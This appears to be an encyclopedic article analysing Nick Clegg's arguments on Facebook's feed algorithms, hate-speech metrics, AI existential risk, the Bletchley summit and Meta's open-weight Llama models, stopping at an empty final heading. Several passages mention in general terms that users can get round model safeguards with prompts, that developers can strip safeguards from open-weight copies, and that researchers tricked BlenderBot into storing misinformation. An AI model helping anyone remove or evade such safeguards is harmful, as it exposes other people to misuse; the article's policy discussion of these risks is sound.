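# Nick Clegg on AI risk, open models and regulation

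## From deputy prime minister to Meta: Clegg's early case on algorithms, 2010 to mid-2023

Nick Clegg, a British politician, became one of the technology industry's best-known voices on artificial intelligence. He led the Liberal Democrats, a centrist party, and was Deputy Prime Minister of the United Kingdom from 2010 to 2015. From October 2018 to January 2025 he worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and was itself called Facebook until 2021. At Meta he played down warnings of AI catastrophe and defended the company's decision to give its AI models away. He had developed much of his case earlier, in a dispute about the software that ranks posts in Facebook's feed.

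Clegg had been a legislator before he joined that quarrel. He worked at the European Commission and spent five years in the European Parliament before entering the British Parliament in 2005, according to the biography in the Hoover Institution's *A Conversation with Nick Clegg on Global Regulation, Internet Governance, and Oversight* (2021). He became leader of his party in 2007 and took it into Britain's first coalition government since the war. His years in politics left him doubtful that media decide how people vote. In *Can Democracy Survive the Pace of Technology?*, a September 2024 talk at Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, he recalled that some Daily Mail readers kept voting for his party however often the paper "screamed at me". He also thinks parliaments should make the hard choices about speech. When lawmakers complained to him about posts that were nasty but legal,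 he told them to pass a law and said Meta would follow it.

In February 2022 Meta made Clegg its President of Global Affairs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, called him "a senior leader at the level of myself", as quoted in the University of Essex's *Nick Clegg is doing the same useful job for Meta* (2022). From then on, Clegg's public statements about AI were usually Meta's position too, and Meta had a lot of money at stake.

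The later debate uses a few technical terms. A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text; chatbots run on such models. A foundation model is a large, costly general model on which developers build many separate applications. Clegg compared it to an "unchiselled hunk of marble". A proprietary model stays on its owner's servers, and the owner sells access to it. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) are public. Meta's Llama is open-weight, though Clegg calls it "open source", which others dispute. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

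### The AI behind the feed

Long before chatbots, Meta used AI to rank posts and to find the ones that broke its rules.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes ranking in four steps. The system first gathers every post from a user's friends, groups and followed Pages, except those it has flagged for breaking rules. A lightweight model then narrows these to about 500. Heavier models estimate what the user will do with each post, such as scroll past it, comment on it or follow its link to another site. Finally, the system combines the estimates into one relevance score and sorts the posts by it, with some adjustment for variety. It adds suggested posts and adverts afterwards. Meta says Feed uses more than 100 prediction models and thousands of signals, including the battery level of the user's phone.

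The rule-enforcing side depends on classifiers, models that sort posts into categories such as "hate speech" or "nudity". The two sides overlap because the same kind of image classifier can flag harmful pictures or help to recommend pleasant ones, as Meta explained in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*. Guy Rosen, then Meta's head of integrity, explained in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) how the company handles suspect posts. Meta removes a post automatically only when the classifier's confidence is above a high threshold, because a post that condemns hate speech can look a lot like hate speech. Below the threshold, it may show the post to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer.

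### "It takes two to tango"

On 31 March 2021 Clegg answered critics of Facebook's ranking systems in a 5,000-word essay, *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*. An article in The Atlantic had likened Facebook to a doomsday machine, and the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* had shown engineers turning dials to manipulate a teenage boy. Clegg objected that such accounts cast people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". He argued that users and ranking systems shape the feed together, because the systems rank content according to what people choose to follow, like and hide.

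Clegg conceded that people cannot see any of this happening, and that suspicion is natural when rich companies run opaque systems. He proposed showing users how ranking works and giving them more control over it, alongside new internet rules from elected institutions. Facebook acted on part of this the same day by letting users switch to a feed with the newest posts first, as City A.M.'s *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed* reported.

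Clegg's other arguments would carry little weight if Facebook profited from outrage, so he also argued that its commercial incentives discourage it. In Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, he told the journalist Casey Newton that advertisers, who fund Facebook, dislike appearing beside hateful posts. Several had boycotted the site in 2020 for that reason. He also said the company wants to keep its users for "10 or 20 years, not for 10 or 20 extra minutes". The point about advertisers is sound for hate speech but much weaker for posts that are merely divisive or engrossing, because few advertisers would boycott Facebook over them.

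The point about long-term loyalty is a factual claim, and Newton worried that most of the data for testing it sit inside Facebook. Clegg agreed that outside researchers needed more access and pointed to a large academic project on the 2020 US election. Its experiments took ranking or viral posts out of some volunteers' feeds, which Clegg said at Chatham House "made almost no difference at all". That is real evidence against the puppet-master story, but an experiment on individual users during one campaign cannot measure how years of ranked feeds affected politicians and publishers, who adapted to them too.

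Elinor Carmi, a media scholar at City University in London, wrote the most direct reply, *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's myth of the empowered user* (2021). She argued that Clegg's rational user, with the time and knowledge to "train" an algorithm, is a fiction. Real people would have to keep track of changing terms, data brokers, trackers on other websites and a ranking system that keeps changing, and they would be blamed when they failed. She also noted that the tango, Clegg's metaphor, usually has a leader and a follower. Carmi and her colleagues had surveyed British adults and run dozens of focus groups. Most people did not know what data are, and many saw no point in changing their settings because the platforms would change them back. Half liked personalised services, yet more than 90% did not want companies to track them over time, which is how personalisation works.

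Her survey was about data and privacy, so it does not show how many people would use a newest-first feed. It does count against Clegg's assumption that people who get information and buttons will use them. His argument also has a gap. Users influence the feed because their clicks go into it as data, but this is well short of control, because Meta decides what the ranking optimizes for and how much weight a comment gets relative to a quick scroll past.

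### What the system cards disclosed

On 29 June 2023 Meta made its fullest attempt to keep Clegg's promise of openness, publishing 22 "system cards", 14 for Facebook and eight for Instagram. Each card explains one system in plain language, including its main steps, the controls users have and some of the predictions behind it. In a post that day, *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Clegg wrote that Meta was also releasing categories covering the vast majority of the signals used to rank posts from a user's own network on Facebook.

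This was more than Meta had to offer its critics in 2021, and some of it was unflattering. In Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed*, Newton noticed that Instagram predicts, among other things, whether a user will stay for more than 15 seconds and how long they will look at the next two posts. Clegg replied that newspapers also pick stories they expect readers to enjoy, and that Meta surveys users and tracks their satisfaction over longer periods.

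The omissions matter more, because even an outsider who had read every card could not work out why one post ranked above another. Meta published many of the predictions its models make about a post, but not the formula that combines them into a score. The cards show only the ten most important models for each system. Meta's *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023) defends this limit on the ground that too much detail confuses people. A longer list for Feed sorts the models into three groups by how often the system relies on them, but lists them alphabetically within each group. Meta has a fair reason for some of these omissions, since the weight of a prediction varies from person to person and details of how Meta spots bad posts would help people evade detection.

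The Mozilla Foundation's *This is not a system card* made the same complaint. Meta wrote of a "balanced combination" of two systems without explaining how it balanced them. It promised "valuable" posts, which on Mozilla's reading of the small print meant posts that people were likely to engage with. The cards also lacked the worked example that Meta's own technical paper had called for, which would follow a real input step by step. Mozilla also doubted that the initiative was wholly voluntary. The EU's Digital Services Act was about to require large platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendations and why some count for more than others. Clegg's post presented the changes as part of an "ethos of openness", though it mentioned that the new research tools would help Meta comply with its obligations.

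*Behind the Feed* (2026) examined 210 on-screen explanations and controls across six large platforms and found that the pattern persisted. Users could read plenty but verify or contest little, especially in ranking. In 2023, Newton raised the possibility that people understand their feeds well enough and simply dislike them. If so, Clegg's remedy would not address their complaint.

### "A sword and a shield"

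Clegg also made a more positive argument at Chatham House. Asked about that year's elections, he said that technology companies regard AI as "a sword and a shield", because bad actors can use it but it is also the best tool for finding what they post. He argued that no workforce could do this by hand, since Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and even 40 million would not be enough. He also said that a filter can look for misinformation without distinguishing between human and machine writing.

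As evidence, Clegg said hate speech was down to about 0.02% of content on Facebook, or two in every 10,000 pieces a user might scroll past, a figure he called audited. He said the share had fallen by more than half in two or three years "for one reason only", improvements in AI.

The number is a measure that Meta calls prevalence. Clegg described it as a share of all the content on Facebook, but it is a share of views. Facebook (2019) explained the method in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*. The company draws a sample of content views, has reviewers label which ones show rule-breaking posts, and divides:

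prevalence = views of violating posts in the sample ÷ all views in the sample

A post that a million people see is therefore a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post that one person sees. This makes sense because a vile post with no readers does little harm. It also makes prevalence a better measure than the number of removals. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that removals can rise because of more hate speech, better moderation or changes in the rules.

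Clegg was right that the figure had more than halved in three years. Kantor's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) reported Meta's first estimate, which was about 0.10% for the third quarter of 2020. The figure had fallen to 0.05% by the second quarter of 2021, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (2022) put it at 0.02% a year later. But this drop was over by mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released, so anything AI contributed came from older classifiers and ranking models.

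"One reason only" is a stronger claim than Meta made. In August 2021 Rosen, in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021*, attributed the decline to better detection and to ranking changes in News Feed. Two months later he credited AI with "a significant portion" of the decline. Ranking is arguably AI too, but Meta could choose to change which posts it promotes without any advance in the technology.

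The audit covers less than Clegg's remark suggests. The accounting firm EY examined Meta's internal controls and the calculation of its metrics for the fourth quarter of 2021, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). EY found the metrics fairly stated, according to Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*. This is good reason to think that Meta calculated the metrics correctly, but it isn't evidence about why the figure fell.

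A single average also can't show who bears the harm. At two views in 10,000, someone who sees 500 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days. But if most of it reaches one minority in one country, those people see far more. Outside experts asked for regional breakdowns in 2019, as Facebook acknowledged in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019).

The figure also depends on how Meta defines hate speech and how well its reviewers apply that definition. Media Matters (2021), an American watchdog, collected hateful posts that fell outside the company's definition. In 2024 the measured prevalence of another category, violent and graphic content, rose because Meta had trained its labellers better, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). Prevalence also leaves out harmless posts that a classifier wrongly takes down.

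The evidence hardest to reconcile with Clegg's claim came after he left. In January 2025 Meta largely stopped removing hate speech automatically. Removals on Facebook fell by 79% while prevalence barely changed, according to the Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*. The institute, an Australian critic of the company, concluded that either Meta had been removing posts that hardly anyone would have seen, or the metric misses much of the hate speech on the site. Prevalence could also have stayed low because Meta loosened its rules that same month, so fewer posts counted as violations, or because AI could still push bad posts down the feed without deleting them. But the figures are hard to explain if automated removal had been keeping prevalence low and the metric meant the same thing before and after the change. Clegg's general point still holds, since nobody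 could moderate billions of posts without classifiers, but his statistic is weak support for crediting AI alone.

### The Oversight Board

A classifier can only enforce rules that someone has written, and Clegg was uneasy about Meta writing them. Most hate speech is legal in most places, he said, so a "private company, an engineering company" ends up making ethical judgments that legislators have avoided. Meta's answer was the Oversight Board, an outside body that Clegg described as almost a court.

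A user who thinks Meta wrongly removed a post, or wrongly left one up, can appeal to the board. A committee of the board chooses which cases to hear. Clegg gave the example of a man whose cat photo Facebook had mistaken for a demonic symbol, and said Meta must restore the photo if the board orders it to. In 2021, when the board was about to rule on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, he told Newton that the company would reinstate Trump if the board said so.

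The Oversight Board can bind Meta only in individual cases. It also issues policy advice and recommendations, which Meta may decline. In an early case about a slur against Azerbaijanis, the board recommended that Facebook always tell users which specific rule they had broken. The board tracks Meta's response to each recommendation and whether it led to any change. Meta reported in August 2022 that it was implementing or exploring 73% of the recommendations, though those it was exploring might never be carried out. The board cannot order Meta to change how it ranks a feed, spend more on reviewers in a neglected language or hold back an AI model, even though these decisions affect far more people than any one post does.

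At Chatham House, Clegg noted with some pride that Meta was the only company to have set up such a board. By March 2026, when he was free to speak for himself, this disappointed him. He told WIRED that the board had done good work but "hasn't become a blueprint" for the rest of the industry.

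## "Quite stupid" models and the Bletchley summit, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 Clegg's critics turned their attention from social media feeds to chatbots, and some now feared for the survival of humanity. In March about 1,100 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI systems. In May a group of AI leaders issued a one-sentence statement. They included Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. *Meta, Google, OpenAI commit to White House pact on responsible AI development* (2023) reported that the statement called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

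Clegg answered in July with an article in the Financial Times, which Social Media Today quoted at length. He wrote that the most dystopian warnings are really about "a technological leap - or several leaps", and that today's chatbots are a long way from superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People were "still in the foothills debating the perils we might find at the mountaintop". He accepted that such advances might one day call for other measures, but wrote that "there's time for both the technology and the guardrails to develop". Meanwhile, he wanted companies to explain their systems, stress-test them and let outsiders look for flaws.

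On 19 July, the day after Meta released its language model Llama 2 for anyone to use, Clegg put it more bluntly on the BBC's Today programme. Taylor's *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually ...* (2023) has the fullest quotations. Clegg said the models Meta was releasing were "in many ways" quite stupid. They worked like "great gigantic auto-fill tools" that guess the next word, and had "no innate autonomous intelligence at all". He said the hype had run ahead of the technology, and that the existential warnings concerned models that did not yet exist, ones that could think for themselves and reproduce.

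He also told Axios, in *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023), that Meta was not trying to build "all-singing, all-dancing artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. But six months later, in January 2024, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term vision was "to build general intelligence" and open-source it, as GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* reported.

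### From "not yet" to "hype"

Clegg argues that existential warnings are about systems that act on their own, while current models only predict text, so releasing these models cannot cause the catastrophe that the warnings describe.

As a claim about Llama 2, this was reasonable. Even the delegates at the Bletchley Park summit that November regarded current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and no existential risk, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. But the argument from text prediction is weaker than it seems, because producing output this way sets no obvious limit on how hard a problem a model can solve. A model needs to be good at mathematics to reliably predict the last line of a correct proof. Predicting text also doesn't prevent a model from acting, since anyone can connect it to a program that runs the commands it writes. Llama 2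 was harmless in this respect because it was weak, which might not be true of the next model.

To conclude that the warnings were hype, Clegg also had to show that dangerous systems were far enough away, or would arrive slowly enough, for society to see them coming and respond. Pointing out that such systems didn't exist yet doesn't answer the people who signed the March letter, because they would agree. They were mainly worried about what laboratories would build next, and they wanted precautions first. Clegg asserted in the Financial Times that "there's time", but the published passages contain no forecast to back this up.

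CSIS found no consensus among technical experts on when superintelligence might arrive. Some thought it possible in the 2020s, while others considered language models a fundamentally flawed route to it. In the same month as Clegg's interview, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent AI, and set 2027 as their target for solving the problem. Other experts shared Clegg's scepticism, but opinion was too divided to justify confidence that there was time to solve it.

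### Wendy Hall's bomb template

The argument also does not cover misuse: a model with no will of its own can still help someone who wants to do harm. This was closer to what worried Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who had co-chaired a government review of AI. She told the BBC that open-sourcing AI was "a bit like giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". In the BBC report, which MyJoyOnline reprinted, she made the comparison after asking how anyone would regulate such models and whether the industry could be trusted to do it alone.

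Clegg called the comparison "complete hyperbole", according to LBC's *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023). He said Llama 2 could not generate images, let alone build a bioweapon, and that 350 people had stress-tested Meta's models over several months. He added that firms were not at a "T-junction" where they could still choose whether open release would happen, because "models are being open-sourced all the time already".

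He was right about the bomb. Nobody has suggested that Llama 2 contained anything like a nuclear template, and TheArticle's *For AI, Meta's release of Llama 2 is a game changer* pointed out that anyone could already look up bomb-making with a search engine. The figure of 350 testers is less persuasive, because it doesn't show what they found. Clegg did describe some findings to Axios, saying that requests for sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had produced "very marginal" issues, which Meta could easily fix. But Meta had tested the model as released, and users can modify an open-weight model.

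His point about existing releases works only if Llama 2 added little to what people could already download, and Meta was promoting it as considerably better. The point also doesn't answer Hall's question about who would regulate these models, although Clegg said he "strongly agreed" that someone should. Academics gave the Science Media Centre mixed reactions. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London welcomed open models that researchers could officially use. Another agreed with Hall that enforcing rules on every user and developer would be hard, and complained that Meta had not made its training data clear. Hall was harsher about Zuckerberg's plan to open-source general intelligence, which she called "so irresponsible".

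### Bicycles, truck drivers and Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the safety of the most advanced foundation models. Around the opening, Clegg offered a second argument against the alarm, from history. "There were moral panics about radio, the bicycle, the internet," he said, and about video games in the 1980s. Hogg's *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears ...* (2023) also reports him saying that critics were holding a "Dutch auction", each trying to outdo the last with an outlandish scenario. He added that people had predicted ten years earlier that there would be no truck drivers left by now, whereas to his knowledge America was short of them.

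A list of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false, because it leaves out the true ones. The internet is also an odd item to put on that list. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, took two opposite lessons from the internet's history in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. The first supports Clegg, because governments once gave great weight to a "Cyber 9/11", a threat that turned out to be close to non-existent, and neglected the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. But the engineers who built the internet were not alarmed enough. They did not foresee that people would abuse it deliberately, and Martin thinks the world still suffers cyberattacks every day as a result.

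Clegg's example of truck drivers is a better argument because it addresses the speed of progress, which his first argument left out. Enthusiasts and worriers alike have often expected AI to advance faster than it did. Still, this is one forecast about one job, and a forecast that comes true late was still right about the outcome. Driverless trucks also need near-perfect reliability and permission to use public roads, neither of which a laboratory needs to train a more capable language model.

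Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, joined Clegg in arguing the optimists' case at Bletchley. He had already called the idea that AI is an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". In July more than 1,300 experts had joined an effort to calm fears of "evil robot overlords", Taylor reported. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, suggested that large companies would find it convenient not to have to compete with open models. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Ng's suspicion of self-interest also applies to Meta, which had an open model to defend.

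Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was on the other side of the debate, along with Hinton, Altman and Musk. He argued that people had for the first time set out to make something cleverer than themselves, and looked likely to succeed.

Clegg called the summit a "worthwhile endeavour", according to LBC News' *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (2023), but he worried that "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" would crowd out "proximate challenges". He wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than micromanage the technology by statute. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, shared his concern about crowding out. She asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an old man off his healthcare plan is not "existential for him". Many civil society groups, most of them not invited to the summit, agreed with her. Some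 of these groups also thought powerful companies had captured the safety agenda, so they were not natural allies of Clegg.

The agenda was also broader than his complaint suggests, and included risks that don't require a machine that thinks for itself. CSIS lists four groups of risks that the delegates discussed: misuse, unexpected new capabilities, loss of control, and harm to society from problems such as bias and disinformation. Matt Clifford, who worked on the summit, told a UK parliamentary committee that the catastrophic risks included the possibility that AI could help a terrorist.

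Clegg was still annoyed about the summit when he spoke at Chatham House ten months later, in September 2024. He recalled asking Sunak and his then deputy, Oliver Dowden, whether it had made "Mrs Miggins", an imaginary member of the public, like AI more or fear it more. He said the "wall-to-wall coverage" of AI's terrors had left her a lot more worried. He thought leaders should talk about medical diagnosis and new antibiotics as well as some "distant apocalypse". He also complained that people kept projecting human powers onto machines. In his view the models were still "guessing machines", though he expected them soon to handle images as well as text.

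The coverage may have been more positive than Clegg remembered. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* found that driverless cars and possible cancer cures dominated prime-time news of the summit. Neither Clegg's account nor the institute's measured public opinion afterwards.

### The White House commitments

Clegg did accept that AI carried risks, and he promised on Meta's behalf to act on some of them. On 21 July 2023, two days after the Today interview, he represented the company at the White House (Yao, 2023, *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments there, which the government had no law to enforce.

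They promised to test models before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also agreed to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the learned parameters), develop watermarks for AI-made images and audio, and publish their models' limitations. But the commitments did not name anyone to audit the companies or hold them to account, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. ...* (2023).

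They also left out Llama 2, the model Clegg had just been defending, so Meta had promised nothing about it. The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. Clegg had told Axios that Llama 2 did not belong with the "frontier models". Leaving it out fits the view in his Financial Times article that stronger systems might need a different response.

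*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and used public evidence from each company to check what the signatories had done by the end of 2024. Meta met 20 items (66.7%), level with Amazon and above the 53% average, but behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta and ten other companies scored zero on protecting unreleased weights. Although Meta eventually gives its weights away, it has the same reason as other companies to guard them before release, and someone leaked the first Llama online within a week of its launch.

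A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so Meta may have had protections it did not describe. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for testing against every kind of risk listed in the commitments. It is disappointing that Meta did not earn it, given Clegg's emphasis on stress-testing.

### The 2024 elections

At Bletchley, the near-term danger Clegg stressed most was interference in elections. He wanted governments and industry to work together "right now" on the role generative AI might play in the 2024 elections. Forrest's *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (2023) reports this warning alongside Clegg's remarks about moral panics. Others were much more alarmed. Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, compared AI-enabled disinformation to an "atomic bomb", according to the Munich Security Conference.

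By September 2024 Clegg found it "striking how little effect AI has had at a systemic level", but he told Chatham House that this could change overnight. He cited a review from "MIT", probably the MIT Technology Review article that CNAS's *AI's impact on elections is being overblown* (2024) reproduces.

In December he published *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024), which gave Meta's figures for major votes in the United States, India, Indonesia, the European Union and elsewhere. AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated. In the month before the American vote, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden and the two candidates for vice president. Over the year Meta took down about 20 new covert influence operations, and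 found that generative AI had given such campaigns only "incremental" gains. Clegg told reporters there was a big gap between what people had expected and what appeared.

Independent researchers came to much the same view. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, which summarises a review of the evidence from 2024, concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on results. It is hard to change many people's votes with any message, and hard even to reach the right people. The Atlantic Council (2024) found that few deepfakes had the impact observers feared, and that people treated most of them more like memes than evidence. Chow (2024), in *AI's Underwhelming Impact On the 2024 Elections*, also called the effects modest. So Clegg's overall finding looks right, and it doesn't depend on Meta's numbers.

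The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The 1% figure appears to compare AI content on political and social topics with fact-checked misinformation on every topic. If political and social topics made up a fifth of that misinformation, AI content would account for 5% of the misinformation on those topics. Fact-checkers also review only some posts. As Clegg explained at Chatham House, they choose from a queue of posts that Meta's software predicts will spread widely, and Meta does not ask them to check what politicians say. A fake that nobody recognised as AI-generated would not be counted as AI content. The share of posts is also a poor measure of harm, since one fake recording released just before polling day could matter more than a thousand trivial images.

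The 590,000 refusals show that either many people wanted such pictures or a smaller number kept trying. They don't show how many requests got past the filter, what the pictures were for, or how many people used another company's generator instead. The 20 operations are only the ones Meta caught, and the Atlantic Council thought others almost certainly remained undiscovered.

Clegg wrote that influence operations were shifting to platforms with fewer safeguards. US intelligence linked Russia to fake videos about the American election that appeared on X and Telegram. Meta could see these videos on its own apps only when somebody reposted them there.

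## The case for open models and what became of it, 2023 to 2026

Clegg's reply to Wendy Hall was mostly defensive, but he also made a positive case for giving models away. He first made it in the Financial Times in July 2023 and was still making it at Chatham House in September 2024. He argued that open release takes power away from a few firms, lets outsiders find and fix faults, and lets users keep their data, and that open models beat closed ones in the long run.

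### "Clammy hands"

In the Financial Times article, Clegg called it unsustainable to keep such basic technology "in the hands of just a few large corporations", as quoted in National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*. At Meta's London office in April 2024, he said that a world in which AI stayed in the "clammy hands" of a few rich Californian companies was "self-evidently not going to stick", according to City AM's *AI can’t be kept in the ‘clammy hands’ of Big Tech*.

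Clegg's argument starts from the cost of building a foundation model, which needs so much data and computing power that only a handful of firms can do it. He told Chatham House that Meta was spending around $40 billion on AI data capacity in 2024. If such a firm gives its model away, a start-up or a university gets a tool it could never have built. Clegg said people had downloaded versions of Llama about 350 million times.

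Meta is itself a rich Californian company. Releasing a model openly spreads its use much more widely than it spreads control over how the next one is made. Yann LeCun, who sat on the London panel with Clegg, later made this criticism of open-weight models in general. "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process," he wrote for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, an attempt to train models jointly.

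Clegg said Meta gave Llama away "partly because we feel we can afford to", since selling access was "not crucial to our commercial business model". Meta also stood to gain, according to a syndicated report on NDTV, because Zuckerberg wanted more control over the next wave of technology and needed Llama to be used everywhere. The models are still useful to the people who receive them, but the supply of new open models depends on one company's business plan. Meta told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in 2024 that releasing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all".

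### Keeping data at home

Clegg's strongest argument for open models is about data. People who use a proprietary model normally send every question to its owner's servers, but anyone who downloads Llama can run it on their own machines, and "none of the data goes back to us", as he put it. He thought this mattered most to governments that wanted AI for the health service, intelligence or defence. He said Britain was never going to keep up in building foundation models, so it would be "mad" not to support open ones.

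This accurately describes how the technology works, and medical researchers already run open models locally to protect patients' records. The independence is real but limited. Meta cannot switch off a copy that a hospital already has, or raise its price, but a government that relies on Llama still depends on someone else to produce a better version.

### Linux, and copies that nobody can recall

Clegg called it a "mistaken assumption" that releasing a model's weights makes it more vulnerable. His example, quoted in Social Media Today, was BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot. Outside researchers found they could trick it into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. At Chatham House he added that hackers at an event in Las Vegas had tried to find flaws in Llama. He argued that open source "always wins out", pointing to encryption and cybersecurity, which rely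 on open-source software, and to Linux, the free operating system that he said had beaten Microsoft.

But the BlenderBot repair went into a new model and did not fix copies of the old one. Meta admitted in its submission to the American agency that safety problems can be harder to fix in open models because the developer "can't issue patches (unlike for traditional software)". It also admitted that a skilled developer may remove the safeguards from a copy.

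A deeper difference between Llama and Linux is that a security flaw in Linux mainly endangers the people who run it, so they want the repair. A language model's safeguards often exist to protect other people from its user. Someone who wants help with a crime has no reason to install a safer version, and Meta can't make them. Outsiders can also read a program line by line, whereas a model is billions of numbers whose purpose is mostly obscure even to its makers, so outsiders have to test it and hope they try the right things.

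Linux also improves because thousands of programmers send their changes back to a shared version. Llama's users could report faults and build their own variants, but Meta decided what went into the next Llama and paid to train it. So Linux's success is weak evidence that open models will win.

In London, Clegg also called it "crude" for regulators to demand more disclosure about models above a certain size, since small models tuned for a particular purpose might deserve more scrutiny. He was right, but this weakens his case for open models, because open weights let anybody make those small tuned models without telling a regulator.

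Meta replies that closed models are less safe than they look. Thieves can steal the weights, insiders can leak them, and users can get around a model's safeguards with prompts. Someone who finds a flaw in a closed model may also exploit it without telling the owner, who then has to find it without help. These are fair points, but the owner of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once and cut off an abusive customer, and nobody can do either for a model that is already on thousands of hard drives.

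### Compared with what?

Meta had a better reply, taken from researchers at Stanford. They argue that assessing a model fairly means considering its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing technology and closed models. Meta gave the example of phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. Criminals wrote such emails long before language models, and the harm comes when someone falls for one, so Meta argued that better defences would help more than restricting models.

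This is the right test, and many careless claims about Llama 2 fail it, but it doesn't always favour release. Each new open model can add only a little to the previous one while twenty of them together add a great deal. The test also gets harder to pass as open models improve. Meta predicted that they would match and then exceed closed models, but the first firm to release a model with a dangerous new ability could not argue that the ability was already available.

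Meta did not release all of its own models, either. At the same London event, Joelle Pineau, its vice president of AI research, said it was holding back a speech generator because the potential for misuse was "too great" for the time being. Meta also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. If outside scrutiny always made a model safer on balance, Meta would have had no safety reason to withhold the speech generator.

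### Is Llama open source?

The Open Source Initiative, which coined the term "open source" and maintains its definition, says that Llama does not qualify. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, gives two reasons: Meta does not disclose the data it used to train Llama, and it restricts what people may do with the model. Its terms banned military uses, for instance, and required services with more than 700 million users to request a separate licence. Real open-source software has no such conditions. Llama also fails to meet the Linux Foundation's own published definition.

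Meta answered that nobody had settled what "open" means for AI and that openness is a spectrum. It said developers don't need the training data to adapt a model, and that publishing the data could expose personal information. Privacy is a serious reason to withhold the data, but it doesn't justify calling the model open source.

The dispute affects more than the label, because Clegg's evidence that openness works comes from software that anyone can inspect completely and use for anything. Without the training data, outsiders cannot rebuild Llama and often cannot work out where a fault came from. His argument about keeping data at home still holds, since doing so requires only the weights.

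### The AI Alliance

In December 2023 Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 other organisations, including NASA, the physics laboratory CERN and the Linux Foundation. The alliance planned to develop safety tests and a catalogue of vetted safety tools, support open foundation models in many languages, and inform policymakers about AI's benefits and risks. Clegg said its shared tools and knowledge would help "whether models are shared openly or not". The firms he most needed to persuade did not join. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI were also absent.

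The group has since grown to more than 200 organisations in 29 countries, and it now has a trade association that can raise money and do policy and advocacy work. Its most ambitious effort is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance (2026) announced in April 2026 with LeCun as chief science adviser. Each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changed weights. The project merges these into a better shared model, which every participant can then adapt and own.

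The first results came in September 2026, from sites in India, Australia and the United States. The method worked, but the Alliance also reported problems. Halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. The Indian site, which had better hardware, finished first and learned little from its Australian partner. Training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in ordinary use. An attempt to build a model that rivals the best is due in summer 2027 at the earliest, if there are enough money and computers. Tapestry addresses the complaint about clammy hands better than Llama did, because its members help to make the model, but so far it is an experiment.

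### ChatBIT and the Pentagon

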